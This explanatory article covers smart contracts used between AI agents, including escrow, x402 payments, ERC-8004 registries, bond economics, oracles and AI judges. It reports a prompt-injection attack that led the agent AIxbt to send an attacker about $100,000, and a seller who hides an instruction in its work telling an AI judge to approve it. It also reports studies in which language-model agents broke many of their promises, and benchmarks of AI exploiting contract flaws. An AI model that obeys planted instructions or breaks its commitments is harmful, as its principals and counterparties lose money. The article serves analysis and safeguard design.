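# Smart contracts among AI agents: what they enforce between parties and what they cannot see across a population

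## What is a smart contract, and why would AI agents use one?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and changes its records only by its published rules. In a simple one, a buyer deposits 50 dollars, the program pays the seller once the buyer confirms delivery, and neither side can take the money out early. Developers first wrote smart contracts for people and now also propose them for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions, including payments, without a person approving each step. Each agent trades on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Smart contracts are most attractive when two agents have different principals and no particular reason to trust each other.

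### Blockchains in brief

A blockchain keeps a ledger, a shared record of transactions, and each computer in the network receives a full copy. Once enough of those computers accept a new entry, nobody can erase or modify it, as Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*. The ledger identifies users by addresses, which are derived from cryptographic keys and carry no names. Whoever holds the matching private key controls the address, and one principal can hold any number of addresses.

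A transaction is a signed instruction from an address, such as to move tokens or run a contract's code. It carries a fee, called gas, that rises with the amount of computation it requires. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount of ordinary money; USDC, which the company Circle issues, tracks the US dollar. An event log is a list of notices that a contract emits as it runs. Software outside the blockchain can read them, but other contracts cannot.

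### From the vending machine to Ethereum

Nick Szabo, a programmer and legal scholar, coined the term "smart contract" in the early 1990s, before blockchains existed. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined it as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract" and hoped it would reduce the need for trusted intermediaries. His best-known illustration is the vending machine, which Szabo (1996), in a longer essay also titled *Smart Contracts*, called a primitive ancestor. Anyone with coins can use it, and a simple mechanism dispenses the product and the change. It can be left unattended because breaking in would cost a thief more than the till holds. Szabo wanted to build liens, deposits and property rights into software in the same way, to make breaking a contract expensive.

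Szabo called these contracts "smart" only because they could do more than paper ones. He added that he implied no use of artificial intelligence, though he did expect the parties to act through software agents. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo (1997) limited the method to relationships that people can specify as an algorithm, and to the extent that the specification is complete.

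In the 1990s, there was no computer that both parties could rely on and neither controlled. Bitcoin introduced a shared ledger for a currency in 2009. Ethereum's founding document, *A Next-Generation Smart Contract and Decentralized Application Platform* (2014), then proposed a blockchain with a built-in general-purpose programming language, so that anyone could write their own rules for ownership and transactions. According to the *Internet Policy Review* entry *Smart contracts*, a contract takes its inputs from an incoming transaction, processes them with a deterministic algorithm, and then either changes its own memory or produces a new transaction.

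A smart contract must be deterministic because many computers repeat its calculation and must all reach the same result. It therefore cannot look up a web page directly, since the page might show different things to different machines. For any outside fact it needs an oracle, a service that reports the fact to the contract, and the result is only as reliable as the report.

### What agents of different owners lack

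A firm that orders from a new supplier can usually check the supplier's registered name, ask other customers, and sue if the goods never come. Agents that meet on an open network may be unable to do any of these things. They come from different organisations, run on different software, and have to find and assess each other with no earlier relationship, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Common communication standards include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Both leave application developers to decide whether to trust the other side.

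Each of the older remedies solves only part of the problem. A central platform can collect ratings, but then everyone has to trust its operator. Web certificates prove who controls a domain, but not how that party behaves. The law is the least certain remedy. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model or the merchant might be responsible, and Visa, summarizing research it commissioned, finds no clear precedents. Marino and Juels point out that if the agent also operates under a pseudonym, its victims may have nobody to pursue.

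A smart contract can substitute for part of this. The buyer's agent places its payment in escrow, which means locking the assets in a contract until a stated condition releases or returns them. The seller's agent can read the code and see the balance before it starts work. It doesn't need to know who the buyer is, because the buyer can no longer spend the money elsewhere. Marino and Juels call this trustless exchange, in which the contract effectively guarantees payment for goods or services successfully delivered. The guarantee depends on somebody or something telling the contract that delivery took place.

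The same firmness makes mistakes hard to undo. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but a blockchain has no procedure for doing so. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds in their own token, which restores a little of that control but requires users to trust the issuer.

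The other reason to use a smart contract is cost, which has little to do with trust. Card networks charge fixed fees that can exceed the price of a small purchase, such as a database query priced at a fraction of a cent. Visa, which has an obvious interest in cards, accepts that stablecoins suit these tiny payments between machines, but sees cards as the better fit when an agent books a flight for its user. That division seems about right, because an agent that pays a known hotel with its owner's card still has most of the usual supports of trade, so the case for a smart contract is weaker.

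### One x402 payment, step by step

The payment standard x402 lets two machines trade with very little information about each other. It is named after the status code "402 Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in 1997 but which then went almost unused. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released the standard in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast from a data service that charges one cent.

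1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the reply carries the price, the token that the seller accepts, the blockchain to use and the seller's address.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks a signed payment, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
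5. The server returns the forecast, together with a confirmation that the payment has settled.

The authorisation in the third step is short and exact. A sample in the documentation of Avalanche, a blockchain that supports x402, specifies the payer, the recipient and an amount of 10,000 units, or one cent in USDC. It also sets start and end times 65 seconds apart and includes a nonce, a unique value that prevents anyone from using the signature for a second payment.

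The smart contract in this sequence is the one that governs USDC. The facilitator calls a function of that contract, which checks the authorisation and moves the tokens from payer to seller. The facilitator never holds the money. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains that the payer has signed the amount, the recipient and the deadline, so the facilitator cannot send the payment elsewhere. A seller can also deal with the blockchain directly, without a facilitator.

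This sequence has no escrow, so the token contract's role ends once the cent has moved, even if the forecast is bad or never arrives. For one cent, most buyers would accept that risk and switch sellers if they were let down. The sequence also doesn't require an AI agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, notes that an ordinary script can make the same payment and leave an identical record, which makes agent trade harder to measure.

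### The ERC-8004 registries

A buyer that wants to go elsewhere next time needs some way to tell sellers apart. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed one in *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for Ethereum published in August 2025. The standard leaves payment to systems such as x402 and defines three registries, each a smart contract that exists once per blockchain and is open for anyone to consult. The first registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. To save money, they keep short entries on the chain and point to longer files elsewhere. Many of those pointers come with a hash, a fingerprint of the file that no longer matches if someone alters the contents.

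The table combines a revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard with Xiong and colleagues' description of the design as it runs today.

| Registry | On the chain | Off the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner's address, its payment address, and a pointer to its registration file | The registration file: name, description, service addresses, registrations on other blockchains, and the kinds of trust evidence the agent supports |
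| Reputation | A score, two free-form tags and a mark if the client withdraws the rating; the pointer to the feedback file and its hash appear only in the event log | The feedback file: who rated whom and when, with optional details of the task and proof of payment |
| Validation | A hash of the request, the validator's address, the agent's number and the verdict | The inputs and outputs of the job, and the validator's evidence |

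An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. Ratings are attached to the agent's ID number, so whoever buys the token also gets the ratings left by earlier clients. The contract does clear the old payment address when the token is transferred.

The scores have no common scale. A client may submit a quality mark out of 100, but Quicknode, which runs an explorer for the registries, points out that the score can also be a response time. The tags are supposed to show what each score measures.

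The validation registry is meant for jobs where a client's opinion is too weak a check. A validator might rerun the job with its own deposit at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that the computation was done correctly. But by mid-May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had observed no working deployment of this registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base, the three blockchains they examined. So for now, an agent that consults ERC-8004 has to rely on what sellers declare and what clients report.

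One developer complained on the public discussion thread for *ERC-8004* that the name "Trustless Agents" promises too much and that the standard is basically a registry of service endpoints. That description is fair for the identity registry. According to the standard's own security section, registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

The reputation registry's main safeguard is to refuse ratings from an agent's owner or an operator the owner has appointed. But the contract only compares addresses, so an owner can create another address and submit favourable ratings from it. Addresses or registrations that one principal controls but presents as independent are called Sybil identities. An earlier revision required the rated agent to authorise each client before that client could leave feedback, but Ethereum warned that Sybil attacks remained possible.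 Szabo described the underlying problem in 1996, when he wrote that "keys are not necessarily tied to identities" and that binding the two is harder than it looks.

### A kept deal and a sound market

Szabo also held that a good contract should spread knowledge and control only as far as its performance requires. He called this privity, after the common-law rule that outsiders have no say in the enforcement of other people's contracts. Public blockchains give up much of the secrecy, since anyone can read the ledger, but the rules that the parties accepted still control the contract. This suits the parties well, but the design only covers whether each deal is carried out and was never meant to show whether the market made up of such deals is sound.

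The second question becomes pressing when agents trade in large numbers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that perhaps no single party can see the overall state of such a system, because its agents answer to many different users and organisations. They compare it with high-frequency trading and the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually explained by the interaction of automated trading programs. This is only an analogy, and most of the markets they discuss do not exist yet, but it shows why the behaviour of each trader alone can be a poor guide to how the whole group behaves.

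Suppose that twelve agents sell the same translation service, each through its own escrow contract, and that every buyer receives a translation and every seller receives its fee. The twelve sellers may all belong to one principal, or may all charge well above the competitive price, but no single contract holds the information that would reveal either. One contract can serve thousands of addresses, so all twelve could instead sell through a single marketplace contract, which would record every price. That contract would still lack the owners' names and any sales made elsewhere, because a contract has only the information that passes through it or that someone reports to it.

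## What does a smart contract guarantee to the parties it binds?

The buyers and sellers in those twelve translation deals all relied on the execution guarantee, the assurance that the contract's code will run as written, whatever either side later wants. This guarantee does not cover the quality of the translation, and it applies only to assets that the contract holds or controls.

Besides locking the buyer's money in escrow, a contract can make an exchange of two assets on the same blockchain happen completely or not at all. If any step of the transaction fails, every balance stays as it was, so when two agents swap dollars for tokens in a single transaction, neither can end up holding both.

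Neither party can change the terms alone. If the cost of computing doubles halfway through a job, the seller may want a higher fee, but the contract still pays the old one. According to Marino and Juels, even a contract's creator normally cannot alter its code after release.

A contract can also cap what an agent spends. A principal might keep its money in an account contract that lets the agent pay out at most 50 dollars a day, and any payment that would exceed that total fails even if the agent has signed it correctly. The cap protects the principal from its own agent rather than from the other party. It covers only the money in that account, so an agent with funds at a second address can still spend more.

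### How large a bond makes honest work pay

Escrow protects the seller from a buyer who refuses to pay. The buyer needs protection too, because a seller could deliver nonsense and collect the fee. One remedy is a bond, a deposit that the seller loses if a check shows that it broke the rules.

Suppose the fee is 100, honest work costs the seller 60, and bad work costs nothing. A check that both parties accept catches bad work with probability 0.4. When it does, the contract returns the fee to the buyer and takes the seller's bond, B.

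1. An honest seller earns 100 − 60 = 40.
2. A dishonest seller keeps the fee with probability 0.6 and loses the bond with probability 0.4, so it earns 60 − 0.4 × B on average.
3. Honesty pays if 40 is greater than 60 − 0.4 × B, which is the same as 0.4 × (100 + B) > 60.
4. The bond must therefore exceed 50.

The left side of the inequality in step 3 is a cheating seller's expected loss, and the right side is the cost the seller avoids by cheating. Without a bond, cheating earns 60 on average and honest work earns 40, so escrow alone would attract dishonest sellers. With a bond of 60, cheating earns 36 on average, less than honest work.

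The required bond rises quickly as the check gets worse. If the check caught one bad job in five, the bond would have to exceed 200, and at one in ten it would have to exceed 500, or five times the fee. False alarms also raise the required bond. If the check caught four bad jobs in ten but also failed one honest job in ten, the condition would be (0.4 − 0.1) × (100 + B) > 60, so the bond would have to exceed 100. An honest seller with a bond of 100 would earn an average of 20 per job, half of what it would earn without false alarms.

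Someone also has to supply the money for these bonds. A seller with twenty jobs under way needs twenty bonds, which favours sellers with capital over new ones that may be just as good. The bond can be smaller when a seller expects more orders from the same buyer, since the prospect of repeat business gives it another reason to be honest.

### Why self-interested agents would agree to be bound

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of two parties who would both gain from a binding promise. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a version in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so two rational agents both defect and get 1 each. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the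 promise.

Now suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. A lone defector ends up with 1.5 instead of 3, and the agent it betrayed also ends up with 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector, so it is better in both cases. Any payment above 1 has this effect. On a blockchain, both agents would have to deposit the money beforehand, since the contract could not collect it from an unwilling defector afterwards.

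Hold-up occurs when one party spends money on something valuable mainly to the other, who can then renegotiate. If our translator spends 60 on a text that only one buyer wants, the buyer can then offer 30. The translator has already spent the 60, so accepting 30 is better than getting nothing. A translator that expects this will not start, and both sides lose a worthwhile deal. If 100 is already in escrow under a release condition that the buyer can't rewrite, the buyer can't force the price down. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that AI agents are particularly exposed to hold-up, because people can start and stop them at will, and they may lack the stable reputation that makes a person's promise believable.

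Commitment can also help parties who want to trade but can't settle on the terms. *A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in an Intermediated Repo Trade* (Aronoff and Townsend, 2026) models two dealers who stand between a lender and a borrower of cash. Each dealer cuts its business with its own client if it expects the other dealer to offer little trade, and these expectations can shrink the trade to nothing. In the proposed design, each dealer reports its client's demand and the smallest margin it will accept, and a contract computes the trade that gives the two dealers the highest joint profit. Cryptography and secure hardware keep the reports private. The code acts as a trusted planner for the dealers. A regulator would prefer the largest possible volume of trade, but Aronoff and Townsend have not found incentives that would produce it.

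### Experiments with agents that can sign contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, studied whether agents that learn by trial and error would use binding contracts. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs act in a shared environment, and each adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward. The researchers added a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. An accepted contract moves reward from one agent to another under conditions fixed in advance. In their prisoner's dilemma, the transfer was 1.5. Wyse and colleagues point out that the agents bargained only over a parameter in a contract whose form was already fixed.

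The main theoretical result is that, in games where the agents can observe everything, every equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward if the choice of contracts is rich enough. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its plan at any stage. The researchers report that in experiments, which included classic dilemmas and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared natural resource, standard learning algorithms found the jointly best behaviour once contracts were available. A high total can still be divided very unequally, which Tewolde and colleagues consider a weakness of this kind of contract.

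These results assume that the contract has access to the full state of the game and every agent's actions, and that no agent can break it. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar simplification in its multi-agent model, which bases payments on all the agents' actions and leaves out hidden actions. A contract on a blockchain has no such access to a translator's work or a driver's behaviour. The experiments are good evidence that enforcement can change what selfish agents do, but they do not show how a real contract would get information about the agents' actions.

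Language-model agents respond to contracts as well. Tewolde and colleagues put six models, mostly from 2025, through four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism in place. They then tried several ways of supporting cooperation:

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score |
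|---|---|---|
| None | The agents play once | 0.07 |
| Reputation | Partners change, and agents can look up a new partner's record | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again and remember | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Agents may let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 |

In the contract version, each agent proposed terms and the group chose one proposal by vote. Scores varied widely between models. One version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14, meaning it earned more than its share under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. The mechanism can still fail because rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues' stronger theorem rules out such outcomes only under the rules it assumes for proposing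 contracts, so how agents reach an agreement matters as much as how it is enforced.

The test by Wyse and colleagues is closer to hold-up. Two copies of the same model each cross a small board of coloured squares and pay for each step with a chip of the matching colour. They hold different colours, so they often need each other's help. In the main version, an agent can promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then fail to do so. Across six models, agents left 32 percent of these promises unfulfilled, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

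The researchers then let the agents negotiate before the game. In one version, a separate model turned their agreement into a short program that transferred the promised chips automatically. Joint reward rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games, up from 61 percent without a contract. When the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a model interpreted it at each turn, both reached the goal in 46 percent of games.

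Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither usually covered enough to finish, so that last result does not prove that code enforces better than language. The agents with ordinary-language contracts went on to propose fewer than half as many extra trades as those with code contracts, apparently because they wrongly thought the contract had already taken care of things.

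Contracts did not benefit both players equally. On boards where only one player needed help, the coded contract raised the weaker player's reward by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger one, who therefore had little reason to sign. When the agents instead negotiated over final points, 39 percent of the contracts on these boards gave one player all the transfers, and a contract enforces lopsided terms as firmly as fair ones. The study used older models, only two players at a time, and one run per board for most models, so its percentages are best taken as rough.

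### Where the guarantee can fail

The execution guarantee is only useful to the parties if the code does what they think it does. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real attacks on smart contracts between 2020 and 2026, which earned the attackers about $1.1 billion in total. Half of the attacks with a confirmed profit brought in less than about $49,000, while the largest brought in $513 million. In most such cases, the blockchain ran the code exactly as written, but the programmers had made an error in it.

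Huang and colleagues also measured how well AI systems handle these flaws. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 performed best overall, scoring 37.5 percent at finding flaws, 43.7 percent at exploiting them on copies of past blockchains, and 23.4 percent at repairing them. An older configuration scored 24.5 percent at repair. The exploitation test cost $2.39 per case. Agents in that test already knew which function was faulty, so the scores do not show that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding one.

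An earlier test produced more worrying results on attack. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting known flaws, up from 33.3 percent for GPT-5 about six months before. The flaws came from public audit competitions, and the attacks ran on a clean test network rather than in a live market. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) puts the best detection score in the same test at 45.6 percent. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but the rapid rise in exploit scores suggests that results from the first half of 2026 will understate what newer systems can do.

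An agent about to deposit money could first pay a few dollars for an automated check of the contract, but at these detection rates, a clean result is weak reassurance. An attacker can use the same tools and needs to succeed only once. Attackers have little to gain from a purpose-built contract that holds 100 dollars for an afternoon, but a standard escrow contract used by thousands of agents may hold millions, and a single flaw in it would expose them all.

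The parties also have to be able to read the code. In 116 of the 541 cases, the programmers had not published verified source code, so anyone inspecting the contract had to work from the machine instructions on the blockchain. Declining to use such a contract seems the sensible default for an agent.

### Upgrade keys

Anyone who can repair a contract's code can also change its rules. Many contracts use a proxy, a front contract with a permanent address that passes every request to a second contract containing the rules. An administrator with the right key can replace the second contract while the address and the deposits stay where they are. Of the 541 cases, 153 used this arrangement. In the other 388, nobody could have corrected the faulty code in place.

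An upgrade key weakens the promise that neither party can change the terms alone. If the seller or a friend of the seller holds it, the buyer's deposit depends on that person's honesty. If an independent company holds it, both parties have to trust the company, which removes part of their reason for using a smart contract. The designers can require several people to approve an upgrade, or delay it for a few days so that users can leave first. A delay helps someone with savings in a contract more than it helps a translator halfway through a job, whose bond is locked until the job ends.

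Even a repair made in good faith can harm the parties to a contract. In Huang and colleagues' test, patches by Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the original attack in 98.9 percent of cases but kept the contract's ordinary transactions working in only 1.1 percent. A party whose payment depended on a transaction that the patch broke would have been little better off than if the money had been stolen.

The asset may also have an administrator. If a stablecoin's issuer freezes the tokens in an escrow contract, the payment will fail even if the contract's code is unchanged and triggers it at the right time.

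### Keys, settlement and the size of the deposit

A thief who copies a private key can spend whatever its owner could. An attacker may also be able to steer an AI agent without obtaining its key. Marino and Juels describe an attack on AIxbt, a popular agent with its own cryptocurrency, in which injected commands led it to send the attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Keeping the key secret would not have prevented this. A spending cap that the agent had no authority to raise could have limited the loss.

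The transaction also has to settle, because computers in the network can briefly disagree about which transactions came first, and a very recent payment may drop out of the record when they resolve the disagreement. A seller of expensive goods can avoid this risk by waiting a short time after the payment appears before delivering. The guarantee also assumes that nobody controls a majority of the network, since a majority could block or reorder transactions.

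Timing can hurt an honest party even when the network is working normally. A contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so a claim may arrive too late if the network is busy or the agent has run out of money for fees. All-or-nothing exchange also works only within a single blockchain. Two agents trading assets on different blockchains need an extra arrangement to link the two transfers, which adds more code and more ways for the trade to fail.

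A contract's penalties are also limited to what it holds, whereas the experiments often allow harsher punishments. In the board game, for example, an agent that could not supply a promised chip scored zero for the whole game. An escrow contract has no claim on a seller's other accounts, so a seller that has lost its bond can leave without further penalty from the contract.

This becomes serious when bad behaviour brings a gain outside the contract. Suppose the translator receives a confidential document that a rival firm would buy for 500. If it skips the work and sells the document, it saves 60 and gains 500. The same check catches it with probability 0.4, but it keeps the 500 either way. Honesty then pays only if 0.4 × (100 + B) exceeds 560, so the bond B would have to exceed 1,300. Few sellers would lock up that much for a job with a profit of 40. The buyer would do better to withhold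 the document from unknown sellers, or to hire a seller it could sue.

### What remains for the courts

A buyer who loses 5,000 dollars because of a bad translation gets the fee back and perhaps receives a 60-dollar bond. To recover the rest, the buyer needs an ordinary legal claim against whoever stands behind the seller's agent. A court can order a known person or company to pay. If that party is unknown, the best leads are often the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because many must identify their customers. Marino and Juels warn that a determined user can avoid being identified by choosing lax exchanges or passing funds through services that obscure their origin.

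Courts are also needed when the asset exists outside the blockchain. A contract can transfer a token that represents a machine in a warehouse once the buyer pays, but it can't deliver the machine. If the owner has already sold the machine to someone else, the buyer has a valid token but no machine, and a judge has to decide who owns the machine.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it lacks a suitable rule for some situation that may arise, which is true of most agreements longer than a simple sale. Suppose the buyer's file server fails for two days and the translator can't get the text. When the deadline passes, the contract returns the fee and takes the translator's bond, although the translator did nothing wrong. A court could consider the purpose of the deadline and excuse the delay, but the code applies the deadline because nobody wrote an exception for a broken server.

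Wyse and colleagues accept that coded contracts may perform worse in volatile settings where people can't foresee every outcome. The parties can add exceptions for the failures they expect, such as a longer deadline when the file is unavailable, but each exception adds code that might contain a mistake. They can also name an arbitrator who can extend a deadline or divide the deposit. This gives them some of the flexibility of a court at lower cost, but the contract will carry out the arbitrator's ruling even if it is bad or dishonest.

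## How can a contract judge work that it cannot inspect?

An arbitrator who rules on a deposit is one kind of oracle. Most contracts for work need an oracle to report the fact that decides the payment, because that fact lies outside the blockchain. If an escrow contract tried to fetch the translator's text from a web server, some of the network's computers might receive it and record a payment while others got an error and recorded none, and the network could not agree on a single ledger. Developers call this the oracle problem, which Kota (2026) discusses in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

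If the text were on the blockchain, the contract could count its words or check a signature, but no simple rule of that sort separates a good translation from fluent nonsense. Someone has to judge the quality elsewhere and send in the result. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into two parts, supplying a candidate answer and deciding whether it becomes final. The simplest arrangement gives both parts to one company. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, has its own staff look up what happened and settle the bets. This works for almost any question, but it takes staff time and everyone has to trust the company.

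### Signed data feeds

A data feed suits facts that somebody already publishes in a standard form, such as prices, temperatures and match scores. In a service like Chainlink, several operators look up the same figure and sign their reports, and the service combines the reports into one value for contracts to read. If the service takes the middle of seven reports, three dishonest operators cannot push the result outside the range the honest ones reported.

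The parties have to trust most of the operators and their sources. If all seven read the same faulty exchange, the contract receives a wrong price with seven valid signatures. Kota cites a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which cost financial services built on smart contracts more than $400 million. A feed could settle an agent's insurance policy against frost but not the translation job, because nobody publishes a figure for the quality of that text.

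### Optimistic oracles

An optimistic oracle accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it with a deposit. The translation job would go like this:

1. The seller's agent claims that it has delivered an acceptable text and deposits a bond with the claim.
2. A waiting period starts. In UMA, the best-known system of this kind, it lasts between two hours and two days.
3. If nobody objects, the contract treats the claim as true and pays the seller.
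4. If somebody objects and deposits a matching bond, a slower and more expensive judge decides, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

Most of the evidence comes from Polymarket, a betting site whose smart contracts hold the stakes until UMA supplies the outcome. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred answers. In Liu and colleagues' data, more than half of the disputes concerned answers proposed too early, usually a routine mistake.

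A low dispute rate keeps costs down but doesn't show that the unchallenged answers were right. The parties rely on somebody who is watching, can afford the bond and thinks a challenge is worth the risk. UMA's usual bond is $750. A buyer risking that much to recover a $100 fee should challenge only if it is at least 88 percent sure of winning, unless it also receives part of the seller's bond. A smaller bond would make both honest challenges and false claims cheaper. The method therefore suits claims that an interested party can check quickly. A buyer whose agent is offline during the waiting period may lose by default.

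The question put to the oracle can also change. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications of Polymarket's rules. Where the records allowed an exact match, 83 percent came after the request to the oracle existed but before anyone had proposed an answer. Many of these probably prevented disputes. In a contract for work, though, a buyer who could clarify the specification after the translator had started would regain much of the bargaining power that escrow was supposed to remove.

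### Juries of token holders

Holders of UMA's tokens judge any Polymarket dispute that goes to a vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens held. The system penalises those who vote with the minority, so a voter does best by predicting how the others will vote. This usually favours the truth, because the true answer is the obvious one for strangers to converge on. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, points out that voters may be afraid to back the truth if large holders visibly support a wrong answer early on.

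In March 2025, a contract paid the wrong side of a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Somebody had proposed "Yes" although, according to Liu and colleagues, no qualifying agreement existed. Another participant challenged the proposal, and the evidence against it was public throughout, but the token holders accepted it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that one actor cast a quarter of the votes. Trading volume was about $7 million, but the losses were smaller because volume counts the same money each time it changes hands.

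At the time of the *SoK* survey, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA's votes, and the top thirteen controlled more than the 65 percent needed to pass a decision. A Wall Street Journal investigation, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that in nearly one dispute in five over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost. One voter who regularly bets on the disputes he judges argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on research. He has a point about effort, but that is also a reason to pay neutral judges properly for their time.

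Even honest jurors would disagree about some disputes. In late May 2026, the company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Traders had made over $60 million in trades on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May. According to Crypto Valley Journal, one side relied on the date of the sale and the other on the date of its confirmation. The same dispute could arise if an agent finishes a translation on Friday but the buyer first opens the file on Monday. In June, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) described a much larger market whose outcome depended on the meaning of "permanent", with nine token holders controlling half the voting power.

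It would help if the parties could spot such terms before signing. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had later led to disputes. The best model correctly identified whether an event had led to a dispute only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A jury of token holders suits public questions whose answers any voter can look up, but not a confidential translation, because the buyer would have to show the text to anonymous voters, few of whom are likely to read both languages.

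### Proofs of computation and attested hardware

When the work consists of running an agreed program on agreed data, the contract can get much stronger evidence. The seller returns the result with a cryptographic proof, which the contract checks with a short calculation. If the proof is valid, the agreed program produced that result. The parties still have to trust the cryptography and their own choice of program and data.

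Attested hardware is an alternative. A processor runs the program in a sealed area and signs a statement of what it ran, using a key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer. The parties then have to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has broken into the chip. ERC-8004's validation registry would accept either kind of evidence, or a rerun of the job by a validator with a deposit at stake. Xiong and colleagues say the intention is to match the strength of the check to the value at risk.

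These methods work well for sorting a database, computing a risk figure or running a particular AI model. They could show that the translator used the model it had promised, which matters if it charged for an expensive one, but not that the translation is good.

### AI judges

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes an AI judge for work that needs judgement. The contract would contain the payment terms and the limits on the task, such as how much computing power the agent may use or which data it must leave alone. When the agent finishes, the judge receives the output and those limits and returns a verdict of pass or fail. The contract then executes the verdict, and if the work fails, it withholds the payment and triggers human or automated oversight. In a related proposal, an agent would lose its bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously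 or negligently.

The researchers caution in a footnote that the judges would themselves need robust protection against manipulation and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Independent bodies would have to provide the judges, which would also have to undergo strict performance tests. An independent body that selects, tests and protects the judge is the kind of trusted institution that many users of smart contracts hoped to avoid.

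Manipulation is a particular danger because the judge has to read what the seller wrote. A dishonest translator could hide an instruction in its text for the judge to approve the work. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same kind of attack on agents that read poisoned web pages.

Kota tests how accurately language models judge outcomes when there is no attacker. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, judged the outcomes of 1,189 questions that Kalshi's staff had already settled. All three received the same web sources for each question.

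| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Three models, majority vote | 82.9% |
| Three models, votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Three models after reading each other's arguments | 76.1% |
| Only questions with a unanimous, high-confidence verdict (47% of the total) | 97.9% |

Adding judges helped very little because they tended to make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 82 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91 percent of the time. In the test, when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77 percent of cases. Debate made things worse, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models talking others out of correct answers. Results also varied by subject, with the weighted vote scoring 93 percent on sports but only 58 percent on questions about companies.

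The last row of the table suggests a practical arrangement in which the models settle the easy cases and people decide the rest. At 12 dollars an hour, the pay rate in one of Liu and colleagues' cost estimates, a twenty-minute human check costs 4 dollars. If about half of all jobs needed a check, the average cost would be about 2 dollars per job, low enough to be practical for a 100-dollar translation. A reviewer who knows both languages would cost more.

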